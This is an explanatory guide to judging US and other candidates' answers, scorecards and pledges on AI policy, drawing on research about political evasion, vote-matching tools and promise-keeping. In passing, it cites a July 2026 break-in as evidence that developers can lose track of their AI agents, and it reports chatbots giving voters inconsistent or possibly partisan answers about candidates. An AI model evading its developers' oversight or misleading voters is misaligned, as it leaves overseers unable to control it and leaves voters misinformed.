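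Neither "I don't know" nor a refusal to answer deserves automatic credit. Jensen Huang repeatedly said "I don't know" to House committees investigating his own company, and people generally know more about their own conduct than about how to regulate a new technology. A refusal needs a reason that fits the circumstances. "I haven't read the bill" is a good reason in the week the bill comes out but a poor one six months later.

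### How researchers sort replies

In 1993 the psychologists Peter Bull and Kate Mayer published a study of television interviews that Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock gave during Britain's 1987 election campaign. They sorted the non-replies into 11 groups. A politician can ignore the question, acknowledge it without answering, question it, attack it, attack the interviewer, decline to answer, make a political point instead, answer incompletely, repeat an earlier answer, claim to have answered already, or apologize.

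Some evasive answers sound firm. A politician who says "I've been very clear about this" is claiming to have answered already, and the interviewer can test that by asking for the answer again in one sentence. Other responses that seem evasive can be fair, since a politician should challenge a question that rests on a false premise.

Evasion is also normal. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) cites earlier research that found politicians clearly answered only 39% to 46% of questions in television interviews. A single evasive answer about AI is therefore weak evidence that a candidate has something to hide on the subject.

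The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues attributed evasion more to the situation than to the speaker's character. People equivocate when every direct answer would hurt them in some way. A proposed moratorium on data centers puts many Democrats in that position, because some labor unions want the construction jobs, but 70% of voters in a Fox News poll cited by Axios opposed an AI data center in their community.

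In 2024 Thomas and colleagues published a newer classification of evasive answers, based on interviews with US presidents. Researchers use it to train language models to detect evasion. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes its nine labels, which are grouped into three levels of clarity.

| Level | Labels |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit |
| Ambivalent reply | Implicit, too general, partial, dodging, deflection |
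| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification |

Under this scheme, a refusal or an "I don't know" counts as clear because listeners can tell that the question wasn't answered. They can mistake an ambivalent reply for an answer.

Research teams competed in 2026 to build programs that apply these labels, a task that is hard even for people. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a collection of 3,993 question-and-answer pairs. Where three people independently labeled the same answer, they often disagreed about the type of evasion. In *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026), ChatGPT-3.5 chose the right level of clarity for 56% of answers and caught only 27% of the clear non-replies. Ambivalent replies are so common in this collection that labeling every answer ambivalent might have scored about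 as well.

ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models probably do better. But no program's results can be more reliable than the human labels they are checked against. The evidence was also limited to American interviews in English until *PolERo* (2026) added 3,574 examples in Romanian. A journalist could sensibly use such a program to flag passages in a long transcript, then read each one before accusing anybody of dodging.

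### Why listeners miss a dodge

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed 333 adults a four-minute clip of a mock debate. The moderator asked one speaker about either universal health care or illegal drug use, depending on the version, and the speaker gave the same answer about health care in both. Viewers then had to choose from four options which question he had been asked.

Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% correctly identified the question the moderator had asked when the speaker's answer fit it, but only 39% did when he dodged a question about drugs. Most who got it wrong thought the moderator had asked about health care. Among viewers who had been thinking about whether they liked the speaker, 25% identified the dodged question, the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers told viewers to watch for dodges, 69% identified it.

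A dodge works best when it stays close to the topic of the question. In another experiment, 243 people heard the same health care answer after a question about health care, drugs, or the War on Terror. Seventy percent of the War on Terror group remembered the question, and that group gave the speaker an average of 2.75 out of 6 for qualities such as honesty and likability. His average was 3.46 when the question was about health care and 3.28 when it was about drugs, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

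Candidates can easily dodge a question about AI by answering a similar one, because the term covers so many subjects. A candidate asked about testing frontier models can reply with a plan to protect children from chatbots, and many listeners will probably remember a sensible answer to a question about AI safety.

Rogers and Norton also had the speaker answer the question he was asked, but with pauses and "um"s. His rating fell to 2.78, compared with 3.24 when he answered the wrong question smoothly. People who judge candidates by how they sound may therefore prefer one who dodges the question smoothly to one who answers it haltingly.

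In the last experiment, with 288 people, keeping the text of the question on the screen during the answer raised the share of viewers who could identify the question after a dodge from 39% to 88%. Broadcasters can do this at almost no cost. Rogers and Norton suspect that the short labels television often uses, such as "the economy," make dodging easier. The label "artificial intelligence" would have the same problem, which a specific question such as "Would you require tests before release?" would avoid.

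These experiments tested whether people remembered the question, not whether they noticed a vague answer to the right question. A caption probably helps less with noticing vagueness. Reading the answer also works well for people at home. When 48 other people read the speaker's answer instead of watching the debate, 94% matched it to the health care question.

### Whether vagueness costs votes

Voters could discourage vague answers by punishing the candidates who give them. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) used an experiment with 1,001 American adults to test whether voters do this.

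Participants first said how much they wanted the government to increase or cut its services, on a seven-point scale. They then chose between two invented candidates, one who took an exact position, such as a medium increase, and one who wanted to increase or decrease services "but did not say how much." Half the participants also saw the candidates' parties.

Across all the matchups, the vague candidate won half the time. The researchers also compared each person's choice between two exact candidates with the same person's choice after one of the two became vague. Becoming vague raised that candidate's support by 0.8 percentage points without party labels and 2.1 with them, so it did not hurt the candidate.

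The gain came mainly from members of the candidate's own party, among whom it was 5.3 points. Members of the other party were no less likely to choose a vague candidate than an exact one. The direction of the 5.3-point gain is more reliable than its size, because it comes from only 114 comparisons, in which seven people moved toward the vague candidate and one moved away.

Wishful thinking explains part of this. People assumed that a vague candidate from their own party stood closer to them than the middle of the candidate's range of possible positions, but they made no comparable assumption that the other party's candidate stood farther away. If a Democrat promises "strong guardrails" on AI, one Democratic voter may imagine a pause in training and another an annual audit. A promise of audits would disappoint the first voter, and a pause might alarm the second.

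Voters who were extremely sure of their own position seemed less willing to choose a vague candidate. Many people have no settled view on AI policy, so it is probably safer for a candidate to be vague about AI than about, say, abortion.

However, vagueness is not very appealing in itself. When neither candidate had a party label and the exact candidate's position was in the middle of the vague candidate's range of positions, only 32% of people chose the vague one. An opponent who takes a clear, moderate position might therefore do well.

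Other research is less encouraging for vague candidates. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas tested the effect of Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care during the 2020 presidential race. The position gave her little or no advantage over two Democratic rivals and hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some voters. A post on the LSE USAPP blog also presents evidence that voters punish ambiguous candidates. In *Choice vs. Action*, Krupnikov and Ryan (2017) question whether choosing a vague candidate in an experiment is the same as acting on that choice.

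The penalty for vagueness looks too small and unreliable to deter candidates. Tomz and Van Houweling examined 429 statements about future tax policy from the 2007 and 2008 presidential and vice-presidential debates and found that 52% left more than one position open. If candidates were that vague about taxes, interviewers should expect to have to press them for clear answers about AI.

### Becerra and Hilton

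Xavier Becerra and Steve Hilton, the candidates for governor of California, would not commit to Governor Newsom's AI safety guidelines on the day he issued them. Kuang describes both replies as ambivalent. Each man endorsed the goal but did not say whether he supported the requirements. But "would not commit" is a reporter's summary, and it could describe a slogan, an open refusal or an honest "I haven't read it yet." A voter should look for the candidate's own words before deciding which it was.

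The order was only hours old, which partly excuses both candidates, but the idea of a kill switch was older. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that Newsom had revived parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, so the candidates had had two years to form an opinion.

The same reply also means something different from each of these two men. According to CalMatters, Becerra wanted more housing but gave no number, and he planned to cut waste in public health programs without saying how. He calls this being careful. Since he would probably be as cautious on any subject, his caution about AI is little evidence of his view of it. Hilton promised gasoline at $3 a gallon and electricity bills cut in half. A candidate willing to promise that could also have promised an audit of AI companies, so his reluctance is somewhat better evidence of his view of AI.

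Becerra had little reason to take risks, since a Berkeley poll cited by CALÓ News put him ahead by 55% to 37%. The candidates probably did disagree, since StateScoop called technology policy one of the clearest distinctions between them. An interviewer could have asked both, "By what date would you decide whether AI companies must be able to shut their systems down, and what would make you say no?" To answer, a candidate could still ask to study the order first, but would have to give a date for deciding.

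### The possible candidates for 2028

Axios asked Democrats about Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control, and only one answered directly. Axios also asked whether they backed a moratorium on AI data centers and whether regulation could make the country lose its lead in AI.

| Who | What Axios received | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff | Her moratorium bill, and no comment on halting the technology | Direct on data centers, open refusal on the technology |
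| Ro Khanna | A construction pause in three states, and a wish for AI to follow principles set out by Pope Leo | Direct on data centers, a dodge on the technology |
| Mark Kelly's spokesperson | "No data centers in communities that don't want them" | Partial answer |
| Chris Van Hollen's and Cory Booker's teams | A bill to make data centers pay their own energy costs | Deflection |
| Chris Murphy's office | An essay criticizing the values of Silicon Valley | Dodge |
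| Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom, Pete Buttigieg | Nothing | Silence |

The deflection is the hardest to spot because energy costs are a major reason people want a moratorium, and supporting a bill is a real action. But a senator who supports that bill could still vote either way on a moratorium. Kelly's spokesperson at least stated a condition, and the natural follow-up question is who decides whether a community wants a data center.

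You can't infer much from a politician's failure to reply to a reporter. Newsom, for example, didn't reply, but he did more about AI safety that year than most governors.

Sanders's wording is also partly to blame. Hardly anyone would endorse machines that humans cannot control, and people disagree about whether today's models fit that description. A candidate could fairly have replied, "Which machines do you mean?" Axios might have learned more by asking whether companies should stop training more powerful models, and until when.

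### Five steps for reading an answer

The following procedure works on a transcript or, with practice, on a live answer.

1. Restate the question in one sentence, before looking at the answer again.
2. Find the action. Look for a verb with the candidate as its subject, such as "I would vote" or "I would sign." "We need" and "there should be" don't count, because nobody in particular has to do anything.
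3. Find the condition, which is whatever would have to be true before the candidate acted, or would make the candidate stop.
4. Find the cost the candidate accepts, such as a delay, a tax or an angry supporter.
5. Ask the follow-up about whichever of these is missing.

Here are two invented 50-word answers to the question "Would you vote for government tests of frontier models if they delayed each one by three months?"

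The first candidate says, "I've studied this closely. Frontier models now show agentic behavior that our current evaluations struggle to capture, and alignment remains unsolved. We need a robust, risk-based framework that brings together industry, academia and government, so that America leads the world in AI that is safe, secure and worthy of trust."

The second says, "I'm no expert and can't explain how these tests work. But I'd vote for them if somebody outside the company runs them. If that means a hospital in my own district waits three months for a better program, I'd go there and explain why. I'd vote no if the wait were longer than six months."

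| Step | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would they vote for tests with a three-month delay? | The same |
| Action | None | Vote for the tests |
| Condition | None | An outside tester, and a delay of no more than six months |
| Cost accepted | None | A local hospital waits |
| Follow-up | "Is that a yes or a no?" | "Does an auditor the company pays count as outside?" |

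The first answer uses technical terms fluently but doesn't take a position, since someone could believe all of it and vote either way. Its claims about evaluations and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) are reasonable, and it may well come from the better-informed candidate. A listener can check whether an answer takes a position by replacing each technical term with a plain one. For example, "Agentic behavior that our current evaluations struggle to capture" becomes "models do things on their own that our tests miss." That is a reason to improve the tests or to distrust them, and the candidate hasn't said which.

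The procedure can be too strict. A candidate who says "No, never" has answered directly without giving a condition, and a short answer may leave out the downside only because the candidate ran out of time. The last step is therefore to ask a follow-up question rather than grade the answer.

Calling an answer evasive can be unfair to newcomers, who may not recognize the words in the question. Someone running for a first term in the state legislature who asks, "What's a frontier model?" is requesting a clarification. The interviewer should explain the term in a sentence and ask again. If the candidate then gives a definite answer, only the vocabulary was missing. If the candidate still has no view, "I don't know" is the right answer, and a promise to answer by a certain date makes it better. A senator who has spent six years on a technology committee has less excuse for saying "I don't know",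 and that answer is evidence that the senator has given AI low priority.

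## Questionnaires and scorecards

A voter reading a single answer can make allowances for a newcomer or a badly worded question. A scorecard is a table of grades based on candidates' answers or records, and its publishers need rules that work for dozens or hundreds of politicians. They choose and word the items, turn each reply into a number, weight the numbers, and decide how to treat candidates who didn't reply. A different choice at any of these steps can change which candidates score highest.

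### What a green light means

The *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, graded the campaign websites of the presidential candidates and of Senate candidates in battleground states and open races, based on a review in late August 2024. A website got a red light if it didn't mention AI, yellow if it mentioned AI without a specific policy proposal, and green if it had at least one specific proposal. The grades were a rough measure of how much priority candidates gave AI, but they didn't measure candidates' positions. The group didn't judge whether the proposals were good, so a candidate who wanted to repeal every AI law could get the same green light as one who wanted to license every frontier model.

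The Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* (2026) uses green differently. It gives voters five questions to ask and sample replies to compare with what they hear. The questions cover regulation, jobs, children, companies' responsibility for harm, and local communities' say in matters such as data centers. A candidate rates green by understanding the problem, offering workable solutions and putting the public interest first. Red is for candidates who dismiss the problems and may be repeating the industry's arguments. Neither rating clearly fits a candidate who has studied the problems and thinks existing law can handle them. The 2024 group would have rated that candidate green for publishing a detailed plan to rely on existing law, but a voter using the 2026 guide would probably choose red.

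The Center for Humane Technology warns that a candidate for mayor may know less about federal rules than a candidate for the Senate. It also publishes a companion guide that advises campaigns on how to talk about AI. Candidates can therefore prepare with advice from the group that wrote the questions, so a voter who wants an unrehearsed answer should add a follow-up question of their own.

Newsweek used votes, sponsored bills and public statements to place every member of Congress on a scale from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster," according to *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI* (2026). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64, on the booster side, and Democrats 1.97, on the skeptical side. On national security, Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9, according to *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026). A Democrat with exactly the average score on both subjects would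 get 2.9 overall, which could be mistaken for indifference in someone who is wary of data centers and keen to stay ahead of China.

Whether Congress divides by party on AI depends on what the grader measures. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their general attitude. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In *What Washington says about AGI*, Zephaniah Roe scored members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Few members had said anything that took it seriously, and ideology didn't distinguish those who had from the rest. Both findings can be right, since a Republican may welcome data centers and still fear superintelligence.

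### Choosing the items

Scorecards based on votes are hard to apply to AI because AI bills have rarely reached a vote in Congress. The Senate's best-known vote on AI, against the ban on state regulation, was 99–1, so scoring it would give nearly every senator the same mark. When a scorecard includes few votes, each one also carries a lot of weight. The American Civil Liberties Union scored 12 bills in the House and seven in the Senate in 2025, according to the ACLU of New Jersey. If all bills count equally, a single vote is worth about 14 points out of 100 for a senator and about eight for a representative.

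Statements are more plentiful, but they can also fail to distinguish between candidates. Progressive Change Institute's *How Dems Ran 2026* lists the campaign positions of 62 Democrats who won competitive races for Congress, with a dated quote for each entry. Sixty of the 62 had called for new limits on data centers, so learning whether a given winner did provides only about 0.2 bits of information. Forty-eight had attacked tax breaks for technology companies and data centers, so that item provides almost 0.8 bits. The list leaves out Democrats who lost, so it can't show whether either position won votes.

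Items can mislead more subtly by making moderates look like extremists, as James Snyder explained in *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992). Suppose 100 legislators are spread evenly along a line from 0 (no AI rules) to 100 (very strict ones), and an interest group scores them on ten votes. If the votes split the legislature at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, only about ten legislators get 0% or 100%. But interest groups tend to choose votes that divide the legislature near the middle. If all ten splits fall between 45 and 55, about 90 of the same legislators get 0% or 100%.

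*The Freedom Index*, a scorecard from the conservative magazine *The New American*, illustrates such bunching. In one edition, House Republicans averaged 69% and House Democrats 2%. The parties do vote differently, so Snyder's effect may not explain the whole gap. But when Democrats average 2%, their scores can hardly distinguish one Democrat from another.

The choice of items matters just as much in a voting advice application, a website that asks users whether they agree with a list of policy statements and shows which party or candidate gave the most similar answers. Stefaan Walgrave, Michiel Nuytemans and Koen Pepermans tested this for Belgium in 2009 by simulating 500,000 sets of 36 statements. Different sets favored different parties, even though the voters' and parties' positions stayed the same.

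At least one of these websites has included a question about AI. Before Germany's 2025 election, the Wahl-O-Mat asked users whether the federal police should be allowed to use automatic face recognition in train stations. That is a good question about surveillance, but voters couldn't learn from it which party would test frontier models.

### Turning words into numbers

Coding means reading a reply or a record and assigning it a category or a number. Mathur emailed every member of Congress to ask whether they agreed with their category. Anxious staff members soon responded that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats moved to "mixed." Representative Dave Min had warned at a roundtable that the country might face "a revolution" if it didn't deal with AI's challenges. He also moved to "mixed" after his office sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation."

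Without those changes, about 69% of the Democrats in the database would have been rated critical instead of 60%. Only one Republican office asked for a different category, because it considered its boss very positive. Asking politicians to check their grades catches mistakes, but it also lets them negotiate labels they dislike. NOTUS is open about this and calls the method subjective. A grader could show both grades, one based on the public record and one given after the member's reply.

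AI now does much of the coding of politicians' statements. Roe used one model to find each member's statements and another to score them. In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) gave an A or a B to 42 senators in the next Congress and 120 House members, meaning that their statements take catastrophic risk seriously. Claude graded everyone first. Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the representatives, so the Senate count deserves more trust. The grades measure belief, and the tracker sensibly lists positions on four safety topics separately.

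Detailed answer options are harder to score. The quiz website iSideWith lets people who oppose cuts to public spending choose "No, reduce military spending instead." This describes their view better than a plain no, but someone has to decide how close the two answers are. On a question about testing AI models, reasonable people could disagree about whether "test only models that could help make weapons" is closer to yes or to no. Two people should therefore score each answer separately and publish how often they agreed.

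### Weights and missing answers

Suppose a scorecard gives two invented candidates from 1 to 5 points on each of five items.

| Item | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 5 | 1 |
| Children | 2 | 5 |
| Jobs | 2 | 5 |
| Data centers | 2 | 4 |
| Security | 5 | 2 |
| Average, all items equal | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Average, testing counted twice | 3.5 | 3.0 |

B wins if the items count equally, and A wins if testing counts double. The candidates tie when testing has 1.25 times the weight of each other item, or about 24% of the total instead of 20%. A headline that B has "the better AI record" would therefore depend on a difference of about four percentage points in the weight given to testing.

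Equal weights are also a judgment. A publisher who splits testing into two items, one on tests before release and one on outside audits, roughly doubles the weight of testing without announcing any weights. Weights can also depend on time. The *2024 Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2024), which rates members on patents and other intellectual property, counts recent activity more heavily than activity in earlier Congresses. That would make sense for AI too, because many politicians changed their positions in September 2026. A simple solution is to let users choose the weights. The Wahl-O-Mat lets them mark the statements that matter most to them and counts those twice.

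Missing answers can have an even larger effect. If B skips the testing question, their weakest subject, and the publisher averages the other four items, B's score rises from 3.4 to 4.0. If the publisher counts the blank as zero, B drops to 3.2 and ties with A. The New American uses the first method, dividing a member's approved votes by the votes that member cast. A representative who missed eight of ten votes and cast the other two the approved way would score 100%.

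A better method is to leave the overall grade blank when too much is missing. The *Founding Statement* of the AI Safety Voter Alliance, a British group, provides for grades from A to F and a question mark for candidates the group knows too little about. Before Australia's 2025 election, campaigners published a scorecard of local candidates' positions on two proposals, a national AI safety institute and an AI act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. Voters could use the scorecard's website to email candidates who hadn't replied. The winning government later announced an institute but dropped the plan for mandatory guardrails, so separate marks for the two proposals would have served voters better than one combined grade.

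### When the grader can reward or punish

Some questionnaires also help a group decide whom to support. In October 2024 the Center for AI Policy (2024) endorsed two candidates who took part in its small pilot survey, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, a Republican, and Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for the Senate in Utah. A candidate who agreed with the group but never saw the survey could not have been endorsed this way, so voters can learn little from such an endorsement about a rival who didn't fill in the questionnaire.

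Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, sent a questionnaire in 2026 to candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* lists its subjects as transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the division of power between Washington and the states. The subjects are sensible, but the group is tied to three political committees and has Anthropic's backing, so a candidate filling in the form has reason to think about advertising money as well as AI. Publishing every answer in full, along with the group's spending in that race, would let voters take that incentive into account.

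The British alliance offers votes instead of money. Its supporters pledge either to follow its recommendations or to give them "substantial weight," and the alliance plans to publish the number of pledges in each constituency. A candidate in a seat decided by 400 votes at the last election would notice 500 pledges. But the alliance favors licenses for frontier AI and limits on computing power, so its A grade measures a candidate's agreement with that program.

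*Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the group Guardrails Action threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation. A threat can produce a commitment that voters can check later, which a polite questionnaire often doesn't, but threats are a poor way to find out what candidates believe. On the day of the threat, a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance announced ads against three candidates supported by the industry's main super PAC, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Voters still had to find out what each of the three would do about AI.

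### Asking a chatbot

Many voters ask a chatbot instead of consulting a scorecard. About one in seven used AI to get election information in 2024, according to Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites recent surveys that put the share at 10% to 15%.

Voting Monitor put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day during the 2026 campaign. A typical question named an issue and a priority, such as limiting new oil drilling in Alaska, and asked which candidate's record fit it best. In the 30 days before the election, at least one chatbot named a different candidate from the others on 42% of the questions. If each question has one right answer, at least one of the four answers to each of those questions was wrong, so at least 10.5% of all answers were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because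 all four chatbots can give the same wrong answer.

Comparing two chatbots' answers is a weaker check than it seems, because both may rely on the same website. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, found that ChatGPT cited one tiny site, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The site's founder used AI agents to collect the information on thousands of candidates, so a voter might be reading one AI system's summary of what another collected.

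In May, two House members, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, wrote to seven AI companies about these problems (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026). They asked what sources the models rely on, whether anyone has audited the models' answers about candidates, and how quickly the companies correct errors. They also asked the companies to promise not to down-rank official campaign websites, which would serve their own interests as politicians. Campaign websites are a good source for a candidate's promises but a poor one for their record.

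A chatbot with better sources may do better. Researchers built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and tested it in 2024 with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Stanford Impact Labs reports that, compared with people who used their usual sources, the guide's users chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences. Users also rated the guide accurate and unbiased, but their ratings are weaker evidence because people who need a voter guide can't easily spot its errors.

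AI policy is a special case because the company that makes the chatbot has a stake in the answer. Anthropic makes Claude and supports Public First Action. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to the rival super PAC and withdrew it after technology workers objected. Elon Musk's Grok leaned Republican in six Senate races tracked by Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026). None of this proves that a company has biased its chatbot's answers about AI policy, but voters can't rule it out.

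Using a chatbot to find evidence is safer than asking it for a verdict. A voter could type, "Quote what each candidate for this seat has said about testing frontier models, with dates and links. If you find nothing for a candidate, tell me." The voter then opens the links, checks the quotes and grades the candidates.

### How to read a scorecard

1. Complete the sentence "A candidate gets the top grade for..." If the ending is "agreeing with the publisher," the grades are useful to people who share the publisher's aims, and to people who oppose them and read the table upside down.

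2. Look up the evidence for one politician you already know well. There should be a vote, a bill or a dated quote behind the grade. If there is only a letter or a color, put the scorecard aside.

3. Find the items on which the candidates in your own race differ, and ignore the rest.

4. Count the item you care about most twice. If the order changes, treat the overall scores as a tie and choose on the items.

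5. Check what happened to missing answers. A high average from two answers out of five may only mean that the candidate chose which questions to skip.

6. Don't take a 0% or 100% as proof of extreme views, especially if the publisher chose only close votes.

7. Check the date. A scorecard from August 2026 would have missed Abdul El-Sayed's call for a pause and Mike Rogers's call for a slowdown.

8. Find out who paid for the scorecard, whether they also support candidates, and who checked the grades if an AI model assigned them.

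## Whether campaign answers predict conduct in office

A candidate's answers are useful to voters only if the candidate later does roughly what they said. Politicians keep their promises more often than most people expect. In 31 of 33 countries surveyed, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises.

### Promises that parties keep

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries with what governments did afterwards. Parties that went on to govern at least partly kept a clear majority of their pledges. Most of the detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the study (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016), which covers 18,743 pledges.

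| Who governed | Pledges kept at least partly |
|---|---|
| All governing parties in the study | 59% |
| United Kingdom, one party with a majority | 86% |
| Sweden, one party without a majority | 87% |
| Sweden, a majority coalition | 68% |
| United States, the president's party | Over 60% |

Parties that governed alone kept more of their promises than parties in coalitions. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party kept more of its promises than its partners did. For single-party governments, lacking a majority in parliament made surprisingly little difference.

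These rates somewhat overstate how well politicians keep their promises. They include partly kept promises, and 755 of the 8,547 pledges by governing parties were to leave something as it was. Parties kept 89% of those pledges, and excluding them lowers the overall rate from 59% to 56%. In Germany, 45% of the opposition parties' pledges also came true, so some of what governing parties promised would have happened whoever won.

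The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check it. "We support fair treatment for all" did not qualify, and neither would "strong guardrails" for AI. When nine researchers separately read part of a Canadian party's program, they agreed on average 74% of the time about which statements were pledges. In another test, seven researchers agreed 93% of the time about whether parties had kept their pledges. If AI promises are similar, voters will find it harder to identify what a candidate promised than to check whether it happened.

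The study covers parties, but most people who answer questions about AI are individual candidates. A senator has one vote in 100, so she can keep a promise to vote for testing even if the bill fails, but she can't guarantee that companies will be tested. Parties also promise outcomes they can't guarantee. Republican platforms regularly pledged a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress. Democrats who promised AI laws in 2026 will control Congress but not the presidency, so voters should judge them more by the bills they write and the votes they cast than by whether President Trump signs those bills.

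### Questionnaires compared with votes

In 1996, the nonprofit Project Vote Smart sent candidates for the US House a long questionnaire on policy, and most of them filled it in. In a 2001 study, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, James Snyder and Charles Stewart turned each candidate's answers into a single score from liberal to conservative. The winners' scores closely matched how they voted in the House.

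Losing candidates also answered, so the researchers could compare both candidates in a district. Most candidates held their national party's positions and adjusted them only slightly to suit local voters. In a related study, the same researchers used the questionnaire to separate members' own views from party pressure. Both affected how members voted, and party pressure was strongest on close votes.

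That is encouraging for questionnaires in general, but less so for questions about AI. Much of the match between answers and votes reflects differences between the parties, and questionnaire scores are worse at predicting which Republicans will vote differently from the rest of their party. Members of the same party often disagree about AI, as Kentucky's Senate candidates did. The questionnaire also covered subjects such as taxes and abortion, on which most candidates had held views for years. A candidate who first thought about frontier models in September 2026 may have changed their mind by 2028.

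A 2009 study by Tracy Sulkin, cited by Thomson and colleagues, found that the issues congressional candidates stressed in their campaigns matched the ones they worked on in office. A candidate who raises AI without being asked is therefore more likely to act on it if elected, though not necessarily in the way the listener wants.

### Why a signed pledge may bind

Since 1986, Americans for Tax Reform has asked candidates to sign the Taxpayer Protection Pledge. Congressional candidates who sign it promise to oppose every increase in income tax rates. By 2012, about 95% of the Republicans in Congress had signed.

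It is easier to hold a politician to a signed pledge than to a debate remark. The wording is fixed, so the politician can't later claim to have meant something milder. The group behind the pledge keeps a list of signers and has good reason to publicize any breach, and an opponent in the next primary can put the signature in an advertisement. But most people who sign a promise not to raise taxes didn't want to raise them anyway, so their voting record doesn't show how much the pledge restrained them.

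The tax pledge has no expiry date. In late 2012, when Congress was trying to avoid automatic tax increases and spending cuts, Representative Peter King of New York argued that a pledge he had signed nearly 20 years earlier applied only to the Congress in office when he signed it. A voter who had relied on his signature could fairly feel cheated. King's defenders could say that the country's finances had changed and that a sensible legislator should take that into account.

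King's argument is stronger for AI because the facts change faster. Suppose a senator had signed a pledge in June 2026 never to let the government block the release of a model. After the Hugging Face break-in a month later, the senator would have had to break the pledge or ignore the best evidence yet about AI agents, perhaps with more than four years of the term left. A pledge never to allow the training of stronger models could become just as hard to defend if researchers found a reliable way to control them.

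A pledge about AI should therefore include an end date and an exception. A candidate could sign, "Until January 2029, I will vote for independent tests of frontier models, unless the government's own testers report that the tests don't work." Breaking that pledge would be harder to excuse than going back on a debate remark, but the candidate could respond to new facts more easily than under the tax pledge.

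### What it costs to fake a signal

Anyone can claim to care about AI safety, so a signal of concern is more convincing if someone who didn't mean it would lose a lot by sending it.

| Signal | What makes it costly | How to send it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| A vote | It can change the law, and it stays on the record | Vote when the result is already certain |
| A sponsored bill | It takes staff time and makes enemies | Add a name to a bill that will never move |
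| A signed pledge | A group will publicize a breach | Sign something vague |
| A detailed plan | Opponents can attack every line | Let a consultant write it and never mention it again |
| A debate remark | Very little, unless it offends supporters | Say what the audience wants to hear |

The order is only a starting point, since the political risk of a vote or remark depends on the circumstances. The 99–1 Senate vote against banning state AI rules carried no risk for most senators. Mike Rogers's call for a slowdown was only a remark, but it was riskier because he was a Republican candidate and made it on the day that Trump called the danger a hoax.

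Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, gave stronger evidence that he cares about AI policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that the White House pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency. He stayed publicly defiant for months, criticized the AI industry's political spending and won his race for the state senate. Someone who cared little about the subject would probably have given way.

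Suppose that, of the 1,000 imaginary candidates from earlier, half of whom would vote for mandatory testing, 450 supporters and 350 opponents praise testing in a debate. A candidate who praises it is 56% likely to be a supporter. Now suppose 100 supporters and five opponents sponsor a testing bill that loses them a major donor. A sponsor is 95% likely to be a supporter, but because most supporters don't sponsor the bill, a candidate who doesn't is still 45% likely to be one. Taking a position at the risk of political loss is therefore strong evidence that a candidate means it, but not having done so proves little, especially for newcomers who have never been able to vote on or sponsor a bill.

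### When an official changes position

Governor Newsom is a good test of the ranking. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. A veto is the closest thing a governor has to a vote, so anyone who trusted the ranking would have expected him to keep opposing such a rule. But a year later he signed a milder safety law, and in September 2026 he ordered experts to consider a kill switch.

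Newsom may have learned something. His veto message asked for rules based on evidence, he then brought in experts to advise him, and the July break-in was new evidence that developers can lose track of their agents. But the politics had also changed. Newsom was a possible presidential candidate, most voters wanted more regulation, and Governor Shapiro had called for federal oversight the day before. The order was also fairly easy for Newsom to issue, since his term ends in January 2027 and his successor will have to decide whether to impose anything on the companies.

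A change of position looks more like learning if the official said beforehand what would change their mind, and if the new evidence addresses their old objection. One of Newsom's objections in 2024 was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous. The break-in is some evidence against waiting, but it doesn't address that objection, so an interviewer could ask him how the new rules should treat small models.

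An opportunist would behave differently, for example by denying the change or by changing back when the polls do. The evidence on Newsom fits a mixture of opportunism and persuasion. The difference matters most for predicting what an official will do when public opinion turns, because one who was persuaded by evidence might keep the position, while one who followed the voters will probably follow them again.

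### Who paid for AI politics in 2026

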